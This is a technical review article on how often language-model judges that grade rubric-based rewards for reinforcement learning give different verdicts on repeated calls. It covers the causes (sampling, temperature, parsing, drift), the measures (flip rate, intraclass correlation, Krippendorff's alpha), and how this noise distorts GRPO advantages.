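# Run-to-run variance of language-model judges used as reward graders

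## Language models as reward graders

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, produces several outputs for a prompt. A grader gives each output a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be an ordinary program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests. No such program can decide whether a reply to a patient is complete and safe, or whether a research report covers its subject, so developers use a second language model as the grader for tasks like these. This judge receives the output and grading instructions and returns a grade, which becomes the reward.

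Unlike a program that compares two numbers, a language-model judge may give the same output different rewards when called twice with the same settings. The spread of grades across such repeated calls is the judge's run-to-run variance. It can arise at several points between the policy's output and the training update.

### From output to reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a pattern that many later training runs follow. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical and scientific questions, sampling sixteen outputs, usually called rollouts, for each prompt. Each prompt had its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a stronger model had written with access to a reference answer.

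One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two labeled Essential require the reply to apply the dosing formula and recommend about 150 milliequivalents. The three labeled Important cover explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, showing the calculation, and using the patient's data. One criterion is Optional, and one is a Pitfall about the danger of overcorrection.

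The training code puts the question, the rollout and one or more criteria into a grading prompt and sends it to the judge. Like any language model, the judge generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some formats ask for the judge's reasoning before the verdict. The format in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) allowed only a single integer inside a fixed JSON structure.

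When the judge reaches its verdict, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for a single criterion. The judge answers True or False, the server draws that answer from the judge's probabilities, and the rollout earns the criterion's weight if the answer is True and nothing otherwise. If the judge puts 0.9 on True and 0.1 on False, about one call in ten will fail the rollout on a criterion that the other nine pass. When the judge writes out its reasoning first, calls can diverge before the verdict, since different arguments can lead to different probabilities for True and False.

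A parser, a short piece of code, next has to find the verdict in the judge's reply. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a study of repeated judging, Ayyagari (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for verdicts in free text, and about 24% of the replies yielded none because they hit a 4,096-token limit before reaching the verdict. Ayyagari attributes the overlong replies to repetition loops under a deliberately small reasoning budget. Forcing the reply into a schema brought the failures close to zero. In a training run, the code still has to handle any unreadable reply by retrying, discarding the rollout or assigning a default grade. A default of zero would give a rollout the worst possible reward only because the judge's reply was unreadable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) accordingly counts parse status and fallback behaviour as part of a judge's reliability.

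The last step before training turns the verdicts into one number. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form, a sum of criterion scores times their weights. Gunjal and colleagues also divide by the total weight, so that prompts with long and short rubrics produce comparable rewards:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

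Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ satisfied and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is its weight. They set the weights to 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, and they word pitfalls positively, so that avoiding one earns credit. The seven weights of the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. A rollout that misses only the Optional criterion and the written-out calculation scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. If a second call changes the recommended dose from met to unmet, the reward falls to 3.3/5.3, or 0.62. The same change on an Optional criterion would lower the reward by only 0.06.

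Other rubrics keep negative weights for undesirable properties. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the absolute value of the weight when the judge finds the property absent, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

### One call per criterion, or one for the whole rubric

The formula above assumes that the judge rules on each criterion separately, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge sees the entire rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the code rescales to between 0 and 1. Their rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so grading sixteen rollouts takes about 120 rulings under explicit aggregation and sixteen under implicit.

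Implicit aggregation also produced the best policies in their experiments. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but brittle, because someone has to choose the weights. But when one judge weighs all the criteria internally, nobody can trace a changed rating to a particular criterion. A one-point change on the ten-point scale moves the reward by 0.11. Under explicit aggregation, each verdict can vary on its own, and the variance of the total depends on the weights and on how the server samples the verdicts.

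Many systems use grading schemes that fall between a yes-or-no verdict and a single overall rating. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, has the judge score every criterion from 0 to 4. The weighted mean makes up half of the final reward, and format, citations and tool use make up the rest, so a run-to-run difference of 0.2 in the rubric score changes the reward by 0.1. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes a rubric judge for report writing with three verdicts (satisfied, partially satisfied, unsatisfied). For other open-ended tasks, its developers use a model that compares each response with a fixed reference.

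A reward can also be computed from the judge's token probabilities instead of the token it picks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes rewards that replace each verdict with the judge's probability that the criterion holds. In the earlier example, the rollout would receive 0.9 of the criterion's weight on every call, provided the probabilities did not change. However, the paper reports that confident judgments end up so close to 0 or 1 that the result behaves much like a binary verdict. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to whole-rubric scoring by computing the average rating from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5.

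### Which models do the judging

Most published runs use small or cheap judges. Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to judge each criterion, and *Rubricon* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to train Qwen3.5-9B. Zhang and colleagues went furthest, using a frozen copy of the policy from before training as the judge, with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

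Price is much of the reason for using small models as reward graders. Liu and colleagues paid $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini to grade the 6,400 rollouts of one training run and $18.42 for the larger GPT-4o. The policy trained with GPT-4o's grades scored no higher on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than the one trained with GPT-4o-mini's. Rubrics also seem to help weak judges most. When Gunjal and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter judge the rubric, the resulting policy's score rose from 22.0% to 26.7%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rose from 25.3% to 27.9%.

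The choice of judge still matters a good deal. Liu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on the same rubrics with each of five judges: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B-Instruct and gpt-oss-120b. The resulting HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, a spread about as large as the gain from training with the weakest judge.

Before training, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compared five candidate judges with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 responses, across five kinds of judgment. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the highest average correlation, 0.714. This is a sensible check, but it can't distinguish a judge that is consistently wrong from one that keeps changing its answer, because both correlate poorly with the reference. Only repeated calls can tell them apart.

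### How the reward changes the policy

Most of these runs train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods such as PPO train an extra model, the critic, to estimate how good an output is. As *Visual-RFT* (2025) explains, GRPO does without one by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Each rollout receives a group-relative advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

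$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of rollouts per prompt. Liu and colleagues use eight, and Gunjal and colleagues use sixteen. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If four rollouts receive rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the normalized advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The policy learns only from differences within the group, so adding 0.1 to every reward would not change the advantages, but a wrong grade for one rollout also shifts the advantages of the others.

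### Variance, bias and drift

A language-model judge can give different verdicts when it grades the same answers again with nothing changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a rerun on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to user prompts. In the rerun, 21.2% of the prompt-level outcomes changed, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because many of the changes cancelled out. The two models were closely matched, so the share of changed outcomes is probably near the high end for that benchmark.

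Bias is the error that remains after averaging a judge's grades over many repeated calls. Liu and colleagues looked at training rollouts on which GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash disagreed strongly, and found that GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of them. In one case, the rubric required a clear statement that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should stand, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Each rating was an average over the judge's own probabilities, so random sampling of the rating token cannot explain the gap. GRPO would cancel leniency that raised every rollout's rating equally, but it does not cancel leniency toward rollouts that break a rule, because that raises their ratings relative to those of rollouts that follow the rule.

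Drift is a lasting change in grades after the judge's version, software or environment changes. Ayyagari ranked ten models on Arena-Hard with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and again with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. About 5 of the 45 pairs of models swapped places. Some change was to be expected between two openly different releases, but a training run would face the same shift if its provider switched from one to the other without notice. Providers do change what they serve. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in their disagreement analysis because DeepSeek-V3.1 had stopped returning token probabilities. Periodically regrading a fixed set of outputs would reveal drift, provided that each output is graded enough times to rule out ordinary variance.

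### Measures of variability

Two measures of run-to-run variance are common for discrete verdicts. The minority share is the fraction of repeated calls on an item that disagree with the most common verdict. Pair disagreement is the probability that two calls on the same item give different verdicts.

If a judge passes a rollout on 90% of calls and fails it on 10%, the rollout's minority share is 0.10. Its pair disagreement, the probability that two calls give different verdicts, is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, where the factor of 2 covers both orders. Three calls all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, so someone who checked the judge by grading this rollout three times would see no variation almost three-quarters of the time.

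The within-item standard deviation measures the spread of the grades around their average for one item. It suits numerical ratings, and it also works for a binary verdict if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. For a binary item, all of these quantities follow from the minority share:

| Minority share | Within-item standard deviation | Pair disagreement | Three calls unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
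| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Papers use "flip rate" for both of the first two measures. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines it as the minority share, and Ayyagari defines it as the fraction of pairs of runs that differ, so their figures cannot be compared directly. On a single binary item, a flip rate of 10% by Yagubyan's definition is 18% by Ayyagari's.

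Published averages are harder to convert because the formula applies to each item separately. An average minority share of 0.10 across a hundred items is consistent with different rates of pair disagreement. If every item has a minority share of 0.10, the average pair disagreement is 0.18. If twenty items are split evenly and the other eighty never change, it is 0.10. Without item-level data, one can only say that the average pair disagreement lies between those two figures. When a third verdict is possible, such as a tie, the minority share no longer determines the pair disagreement even for a single item. The minority share can then also exceed one half, and it reached 56% for one of Yagubyan's items.

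Ayyagari also splits the average flip rate into two factors, the share of items whose verdict ever changes (the waver fraction) and the average flip rate among those items. The waver fraction grows with the number of calls, so it is comparable only between studies that made the same number of calls. For example, an item with a minority share of 0.10 has a 27% chance of showing a change within three calls and a 65% chance within ten.

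The intraclass correlation compares a judge's noise with the real differences between the items it grades. In its simplest form, it is the variance between items divided by the total variance, so 1 means repeated calls on the same item never differ and 0 means the grades are all noise. Yagubyan found 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini on ratings from 1 to 10, with a within-item standard deviation of about 0.6 points across the two judges.

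The intraclass correlation depends on the items as much as on the judge. In Yagubyan's data, the variance was about 0.44 between items and 0.36 within them, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.55. If the same judges had graded a mixture of excellent and terrible answers with a between-item variance of 4, the correlation would have been 0.92 with the same noise. GRPO compares rollouts that one policy wrote for one prompt, and these often resemble each other. When they do, an intraclass correlation measured on a varied benchmark overstates the judge's reliability in training.

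## How often repeated grading gives a different result

Estimates of how often a judge's verdict changes on a repeat call range from about one pair of calls in a thousand to more than one in four. Part of that range reflects real differences between judges. Much of the rest comes from how close in quality the graded answers were and which measure of disagreement each study reported. Nearly all the evidence comes from benchmarks, where a judge compares or scores finished answers. Only one small check, on ten rollouts, used a judge that was supplying rewards for training.

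### Judges that sample their verdicts

Yagubyan tested two older, cheap OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 tasks in ten categories such as coding, writing and ethics. Each task came with two answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Each judge compared the two answers 50 times and separately scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10, for 8,700 calls in all. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, was the default, 1.0.

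The average minority share in the comparisons was 13.6% (13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini), so roughly one call in seven went against the judge's usual verdict. Ignoring ties, this corresponds to a pair disagreement between 14% and 21%. The disagreement was spread unevenly across tasks. The median task had a minority share of only 4% with GPT-4o-mini and 6% with GPT-4.1-mini, and around a third of the tasks got the same verdict on all 50 calls. But eight of the 29 tasks (28%) had a minority share above 20% with each judge.

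Some of this may not be random variation. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between calls, which is good practice for cancelling out a preference for whichever answer comes first, but it also adds any such preference to the flip rate. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a minority share near 50% under this design, even though its verdict would never change if the order stayed fixed. GPT-4o-mini did lean towards the first answer, so part of its 13.3% is probably an order effect.

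The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and this narrow range of quality helps explain Yagubyan's low intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77. The noise was still large for ranking similar answers. The two answers' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while the within-item standard deviation was about 0.6. If the errors were normally distributed, scoring each answer once would put a pair in the wrong order about a third of the time even at the larger gap.

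Open-weight judges varied at least as much. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on their own server, three times each, at a temperature of 0.6. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between runs, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8.

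None of the three judges reached an alpha of 0.8 on SummaC, a benchmark that asks whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen. On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two models' replies over a two-turn conversation, alpha was lower, at 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 for DeepSeek and 0.56 for Qwen. Qwen had the highest alpha but gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so on average two Qwen runs disagreed on at least 25.8% of the conversations.

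Reliability also depended on what the judge was rating. On SummEval, which asks for ratings of summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly reliable on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. This may be partly because most of the summaries were about equally fluent, which would lower alpha.

This noise also affects measurements of how well judges agree with one another. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three judges pick the best of five answers to reasoning questions. They ran this 100 times at a temperature of 0.25, changing only the random seed, and calculated the agreement between the judges in each round. Agreement was between 0.40 and 0.47 in the middle half of the rounds but ranged from 0.17 to 1.0 overall, so a single round could have shown the judges agreeing perfectly or hardly at all.

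### Judges at temperature zero

Hosted judges vary between repeated calls even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick the likeliest token. The variation apparently comes from how servers carry out the arithmetic.

Ayyagari measured this with four judges, all served through Google Cloud, and fixed answers from ten candidate models. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compared each candidate's answer with one from a fixed reference model, an older version of GPT-4. Each judge ran all 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons and 8,050 AlpacaEval 2 comparisons ten times. The reference answer always came first, so a preference for one position could not add flips as it could in Yagubyan's design. On MT-Bench, the judge scored each reply from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari counted how often the order of two candidates changed between runs, including changes to or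 from a tie.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | incomplete | 14.71% |

These are all rates of pair disagreement. Haiku, the most stable judge, changed its Arena-Hard verdicts about one-fortieth as often as the least stable judge on the same platform and answers. It was also the smallest and cheapest of the three Claude models, so a more expensive judge is not necessarily more consistent. It isn't clear why Haiku was so stable. Ayyagari did not prevent the platform from returning stored replies, which would have hidden some of the variation. All the figures are therefore lower bounds, and stored replies could have hidden more variation for some judges than for others.

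Scores on a continuous scale also vary at temperature zero. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, on measures such as faithfulness to a source document. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed, and graded 200 items per task ten times. The typical standard deviation for one item was 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the measure.

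### A check on a rubric judge

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the evidence closest to a training run in a short appendix to *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with rubrics of about seven items each. Their judge was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which decided in a single call whether the rollout satisfied each rubric item and which step of the solution the item referred to.

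Xie and colleagues graded ten fixed rollouts ten times each with the same prompt to measure how much the judge varied. The agreement rate was 0.983 for verdicts on rubric items and 0.997 for step numbers. They conclude that the judge's randomness is too small to explain their reported gains over ordinary rubric rewards, which seems right because both methods used the same judge.

The sample is small, though, with ten rollouts of seven items each giving only about 70 verdicts per round of grading. If 0.983 is the share of matching pairs, two items on which the judge split five to five would produce nearly all of the disagreement. A different ten rollouts could easily have given 0.96 or 0.99.

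The rubrics were also unusually easy to apply consistently. In the published examples, the judge has to decide such things as whether the solution expands a particular product correctly and whether the final answer equals 10. These items leave much less room for interpretation than whether a reply to a patient is sufficiently clear. Rubrics for medical advice or report writing would probably produce more disagreement, but the check did not cover them.

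Xie and colleagues also compared the judge with two human annotators on 664 rubric items from 100 rollouts and found 89.3% agreement. The judge therefore differed from the annotators on about 11% of items, while its own repeated grades differed on only about 2%. Some of that 11% must be human error, but most of the judge's errors still appear to be consistent, so repeating the grading would not remove them.

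### Why the figures differ

Converting the results to pair disagreement removes one source of confusion. The ranges for Yagubyan and for Haldar and Hockenmaier are bounds because neither study reports pair disagreement directly.

| Study | Judge | Task | Pair disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B, temperature 0.6 | Compare two conversations | 26–39% |
| *Behind Aggregate Scores* | GPT-4.1, temperature 0 | Compare two closely matched models, in both orders | 21% |
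| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, temperature 1.0 | Compare two strong answers in shuffled order | 14–21% |
| Ayyagari | Four judges, temperature 0 | Compare ten models with a fixed reference | 0.1–10% |
| Xie and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Check rubric items | About 2% |

A large gap remains after the conversion, and chance agreement does not explain it either. Raw agreement can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that two raters who each pick the same label 95% of the time, at random, will agree on about 90% of items. But the rubric judge's agreement would still be high after correcting for this. If half of all rubric items were satisfied, 98.3% agreement would mean an alpha of about 0.97, and if only one in ten were, it would be about 0.91. Both are well above the best result in *Rating Roulette*.

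How close the two answers are probably matters more than anything else. In Ayyagari's pilot on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, the judges compared two Gemini models of the same generation, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Haiku 4.5's pair disagreement was 2.9% in the pilot, more than twenty times its rate in the main experiment, where most candidates were far newer than the reference model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell much less, from 6–8% in the pilot to 5% in the main experiment. The verdict format also changed between the two experiments, from free text to a fixed schema, so closeness may not account for the whole difference.

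The near-tie between the two models also helps explain the 21.2% rate in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, even though GPT-4.1 ran at temperature zero. Each outcome also combined two calls, one for each order of the answers, which gave it two chances to change. A tie in one order and a slight preference in the other counted as a win, but treating those cases as ties lowered the rate only to 19.3%.

The rate of disagreement also depends on how many verdicts the judge can choose from. Most of GPT-4.1's changes were between a win and a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. A judge with only two verdicts can't switch between a win and a tie. A study that counts those changes will therefore report more disagreement than one that counts only reversals. Asking for the verdict alone, without reasoning, lowered GPT-4.1's rate to between 2% and 7%, although that prompt also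 dropped several other instructions.

A judge's scores can also vary between runs because its prompt lacks necessary context. Ayyagari had the judges score the second turn of each MT-Bench conversation without showing them the first, so some requests, such as one to revise the previous answer, made little sense. Gemini's disagreement rate rose from 5.4% on first turns to 7.5% on second turns, and the other three judges were also less stable on second turns. The same could happen in training if a grading prompt leaves out part of the conversation or a document that the rubric refers to.

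Temperature explains some of the gap, since Yagubyan's flip rates fell at temperature zero. It can't be the main explanation, because GPT-4.1 at temperature zero was about as unstable as Yagubyan's judges at temperature 1.0. How much the grading format contributes is still uncertain, because no study has tested the same judge on the same rollouts with both pairwise comparison and rubric grading.

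### Variance concentrates in borderline items

Most items in these studies got the same result on every run, while results for a minority changed often. In Ayyagari's main experiment, Gemini returned the same Arena-Hard verdict on all ten runs for 87.5% of the comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, pairs of runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

Among the comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed across ten runs, only 26% had a single verdict that differed from the other nine, and half were split three to seven or closer. When one verdict differs, 20% of pairs of runs disagree, compared with 56% when the verdicts are split evenly.

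The other judges were similar on the items where their verdicts changed at all, with two runs disagreeing 34% to 40% of the time. They differed in the share of items where this happened, which works out to about 0.4% for Haiku on Arena-Hard and 14% for Sonnet 4.5.

Yagubyan makes a similar point by splitting the 29 tasks into 14 easy ones, with an average minority share of 2.9%, and 15 hard ones, with an average of 23.6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yagubyan defined a hard task as one with a minority share of at least 10%, which guarantees a gap between the two averages.

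*Behind Aggregate Scores* used one run to measure how strongly GPT-4.1 preferred one answer, on a scale from 0 for a tie to 2 for a strong preference in both answer orders. It used two other runs to see whether the outcome changed.

| Strength of preference in a separate run | Outcomes that changed between two other runs |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1.0 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
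| 2.0 | 5.5% |

Since the preference came from a separate run, the method doesn't guarantee the pattern. The pattern also fits how a judge produces a verdict. When "pass" and "fail" are almost equally likely, sampling gives each verdict in about half the calls, and at temperature zero a small shift in the probabilities may change the verdict.

An item can be borderline for one judge and clear for another. On the ethics tasks, Yagubyan measured an average minority share of 0% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for GPT-4.1-mini. On the coding tasks, the shares were 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each category had only two or three tasks, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that a team can't find its unstable criteria by testing a different judge. A split verdict also doesn't prove that two answers are equally good, since a judge may give inconsistent verdicts because it can't determine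 which answer is correct.

### Benchmark totals and single rewards

Flips in opposite directions largely cancel in a benchmark score. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between GPT-4.1's first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Averaging also shrinks the noise in numerical scores. In *MÖVE*, an individual grade had a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the average of 200 such grades should have a standard deviation of about 0.05/√200, or 0.004. Consistent with this, Dalerci and colleagues found 95% confidence intervals for the averages 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

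Rankings were also fairly stable in Ayyagari's experiment, at least with Gemini as the judge. No candidate switched between beating the reference and losing to it with any of the four judges. Gemini produced the same top three and top five in all ten runs, although two Llama models in the middle of the AlpacaEval ranking swapped places in four of them.

The Claude judges reordered closely matched candidates more often. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed in more than half of run pairs. Even Haiku's top five changed in at least 36% of pairs, because two candidates were almost tied for fifth place and a few flips could swap them. When candidates are close enough, their order can change between runs even in totals over 500 prompts.

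Run-to-run variance affects a training reward much more than a score averaged over hundreds of grades. The training algorithm compares a handful of rollouts for the same prompt, often after a single judge call per rollout or criterion, and updates the policy on the result.

Even if a judge rarely changes a verdict on a second grading, it could still change at least one in a large share of training groups. For the rubric judge of Xie and colleagues, suppose each verdict has a 1.7% chance of changing and that verdicts vary independently. A seven-item rubric would then have an 11% chance of at least one change, and a group of eight rollouts, the size they used, would have a 62% chance. The true figure for the group is probably lower because the changes cluster in a few borderline items.

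How much damage a change does depends on the other rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group deserve the same reward, and the judge wrongly fails one of them on a criterion worth δ. The group's mean falls by δ/8 and its standard deviation becomes δ√7/8, so the advantage of that rollout is

$$A = \frac{-\delta + \delta/8}{\delta\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

The criterion's weight cancels out, so wrongly failing a rollout on a minor optional item worth 0.06 of the reward produces the same penalty as wrongly failing it on the most important one. The other seven rollouts each receive an advantage of +0.38, although they were no better. If the group's rewards already had a standard deviation of 0.2, the same 0.06 error would lower the rollout's advantage by only about 0.26.

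*SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to be suspicious of noise estimates that report only how far the scores move. In rubric-based training, it argues, the size of a score discrepancy does not fully determine how grader randomness affects a GRPO update. Because noise may reverse the direction of an update, the paper's method recalibrates the advantages and skips updates where it estimates that risk to be too high.

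Xie and colleagues are less concerned, and suggest that normalizing across rollouts averages out noise that is uncorrelated between them. That seems too optimistic for a single group. Subtracting the mean cancels only errors that all the rollouts share. It leaves independent errors almost unchanged, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes them larger.

Independent errors should partly cancel over the thousands of groups in a training run, since the judge will sometimes score a rollout too high and sometimes too low, but they still make the updates noisier. The problem probably also grows during training, because a policy's rollouts for the same prompt tend to become more alike as it improves, so the judge's noise accounts for most of the score differences in more groups.

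## Temperature and sampling

A judge's grades vary from run to run partly because the server picks each token of the reply at random, and the temperature controls how random the choice is. Lowering the temperature makes most judges more repeatable, but it can also make a judge that is almost evenly split between two verdicts return the same one every time, whether or not that verdict is correct.

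### From token scores to a verdict

Before the server picks a token, the model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the step from logits to verdict probabilities as

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(a_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(a_u/T)}$$

Here $a_v$ is the logit of verdict $v$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all verdicts. With two verdicts, the odds of a pass at temperature $T$ are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/T$. A criterion that passes with probability 0.6 at a temperature of 1.0 has odds of 1.5 to 1. At 0.5, the odds become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, and the pass probability rises to 0.69. At 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, where servers take the token with the highest logit.

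| Pass probability at temperature 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 0.5 | At 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Temperature never changes which verdict is more likely. Li and colleagues infer that it mainly affects how reproducible the verdicts are and has little effect on average accuracy. But it changes the average grade. A criterion with a pass probability of 0.6 at temperature 1.0 earns 60% of its weight on average at that temperature and 98% at temperature 0.1.

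The formula describes a single token, but many judges write a paragraph or more of reasoning before the verdict, and the server samples every token of it. Suppose a criterion asks whether a reply explains a drug's risks clearly, and the reply lists all the risks in technical language. In some calls the judge's reasoning starts from the complete list, and by the time it reaches the verdict the probability of a pass is 0.95. In others it starts from the jargon, and the probability is 0.05. If 60% of calls start from the list, the criterion passes on 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of calls, even though the judge is nearly certain of its verdict each time it gives one. (This is also why using the verdict's probability in place of a sampled verdict works best for judges that answer without reasoning first.)

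Li and colleagues measured how asking judges for reasoning affects their consistency. They used 350 MT-Bench items, for which humans had chosen the better of two answers, and 150 harder MMLU-Pro items, for which GPT-5.4 supplied the reference verdicts. Each judge graded every item ten times per temperature with different random seeds, giving either a verdict alone or a brief explanation followed by a verdict. At a temperature of 1.0, asking for an explanation raised pair disagreement on MT-Bench comparisons from about 1% to 4% for Gemma 3 27B and from 4% to 10% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

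Some of Qwen's increase may come from unreadable replies, which made up 6% of its output when the prompt asked for an explanation and almost none otherwise. Gemma had practically no unreadable replies at that temperature, so its increase is better evidence that reasoning adds variance. The prompt that asked for an explanation also listed qualities to compare, such as accuracy and depth, so the two prompts differed in more than whether they asked for reasoning.

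### The variance of a rubric score

One can treat a judge's verdict on a criterion as a random draw $c$ that is 1 (pass) with probability $p$ and 0 (fail) otherwise, however the judge reaches it. The mean of $c$ is $p$. Because $c$ is always 0 or 1, $c^2 = c$, so the mean of $c^2$ is also $p$ and the variance of $c$ is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Multiplying the verdict by a weight $w$ multiplies its variance by $w^2$.

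In the training setup of Zhang and colleagues, a separate call decides each criterion. The draws are then independent for a given rollout, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \sum_j w_j^2 \, p_j (1 - p_j)$$

The weights here are already divided by the rubric's total weight. Zhang and colleagues divide by the sum of the positive weights only, because their rubrics can contain penalties. A penalty adds as much variance as a credit of the same size, because the formula squares the weight.

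A rubric might have ten criteria, each with a weight of 0.1. If the judge always gives the same verdict on eight of them and independently passes each of the other two half the time, the reward has a variance of 2 × 0.1² × 0.25 = 0.005 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. The two uncertain criteria add 0, 0.1 or 0.2 to the reward, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so two gradings of the same rollout give different rewards 62.5% of the time.

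Suppose a second rollout has the same two uncertain criteria but also satisfies one criterion that the first clearly misses, so its reward should be 0.1 higher. With one grading each, the second rollout scores higher about 69% of the time, ties 25% of the time and scores lower 6% of the time. GRPO therefore gives the better rollout no advantage over the other in nearly a third of such comparisons.

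Ten equally weighted criteria that each pass with probability 0.95 give a standard deviation of 0.07, as much noise as a few evenly split criteria. Unequal weights matter more, because a criterion's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its weight. In the bicarbonate rubric of Gunjal and colleagues, an evenly split verdict on an Essential criterion gives the reward a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the Optional criterion. The Essential criterion therefore contributes eleven times as much variance.

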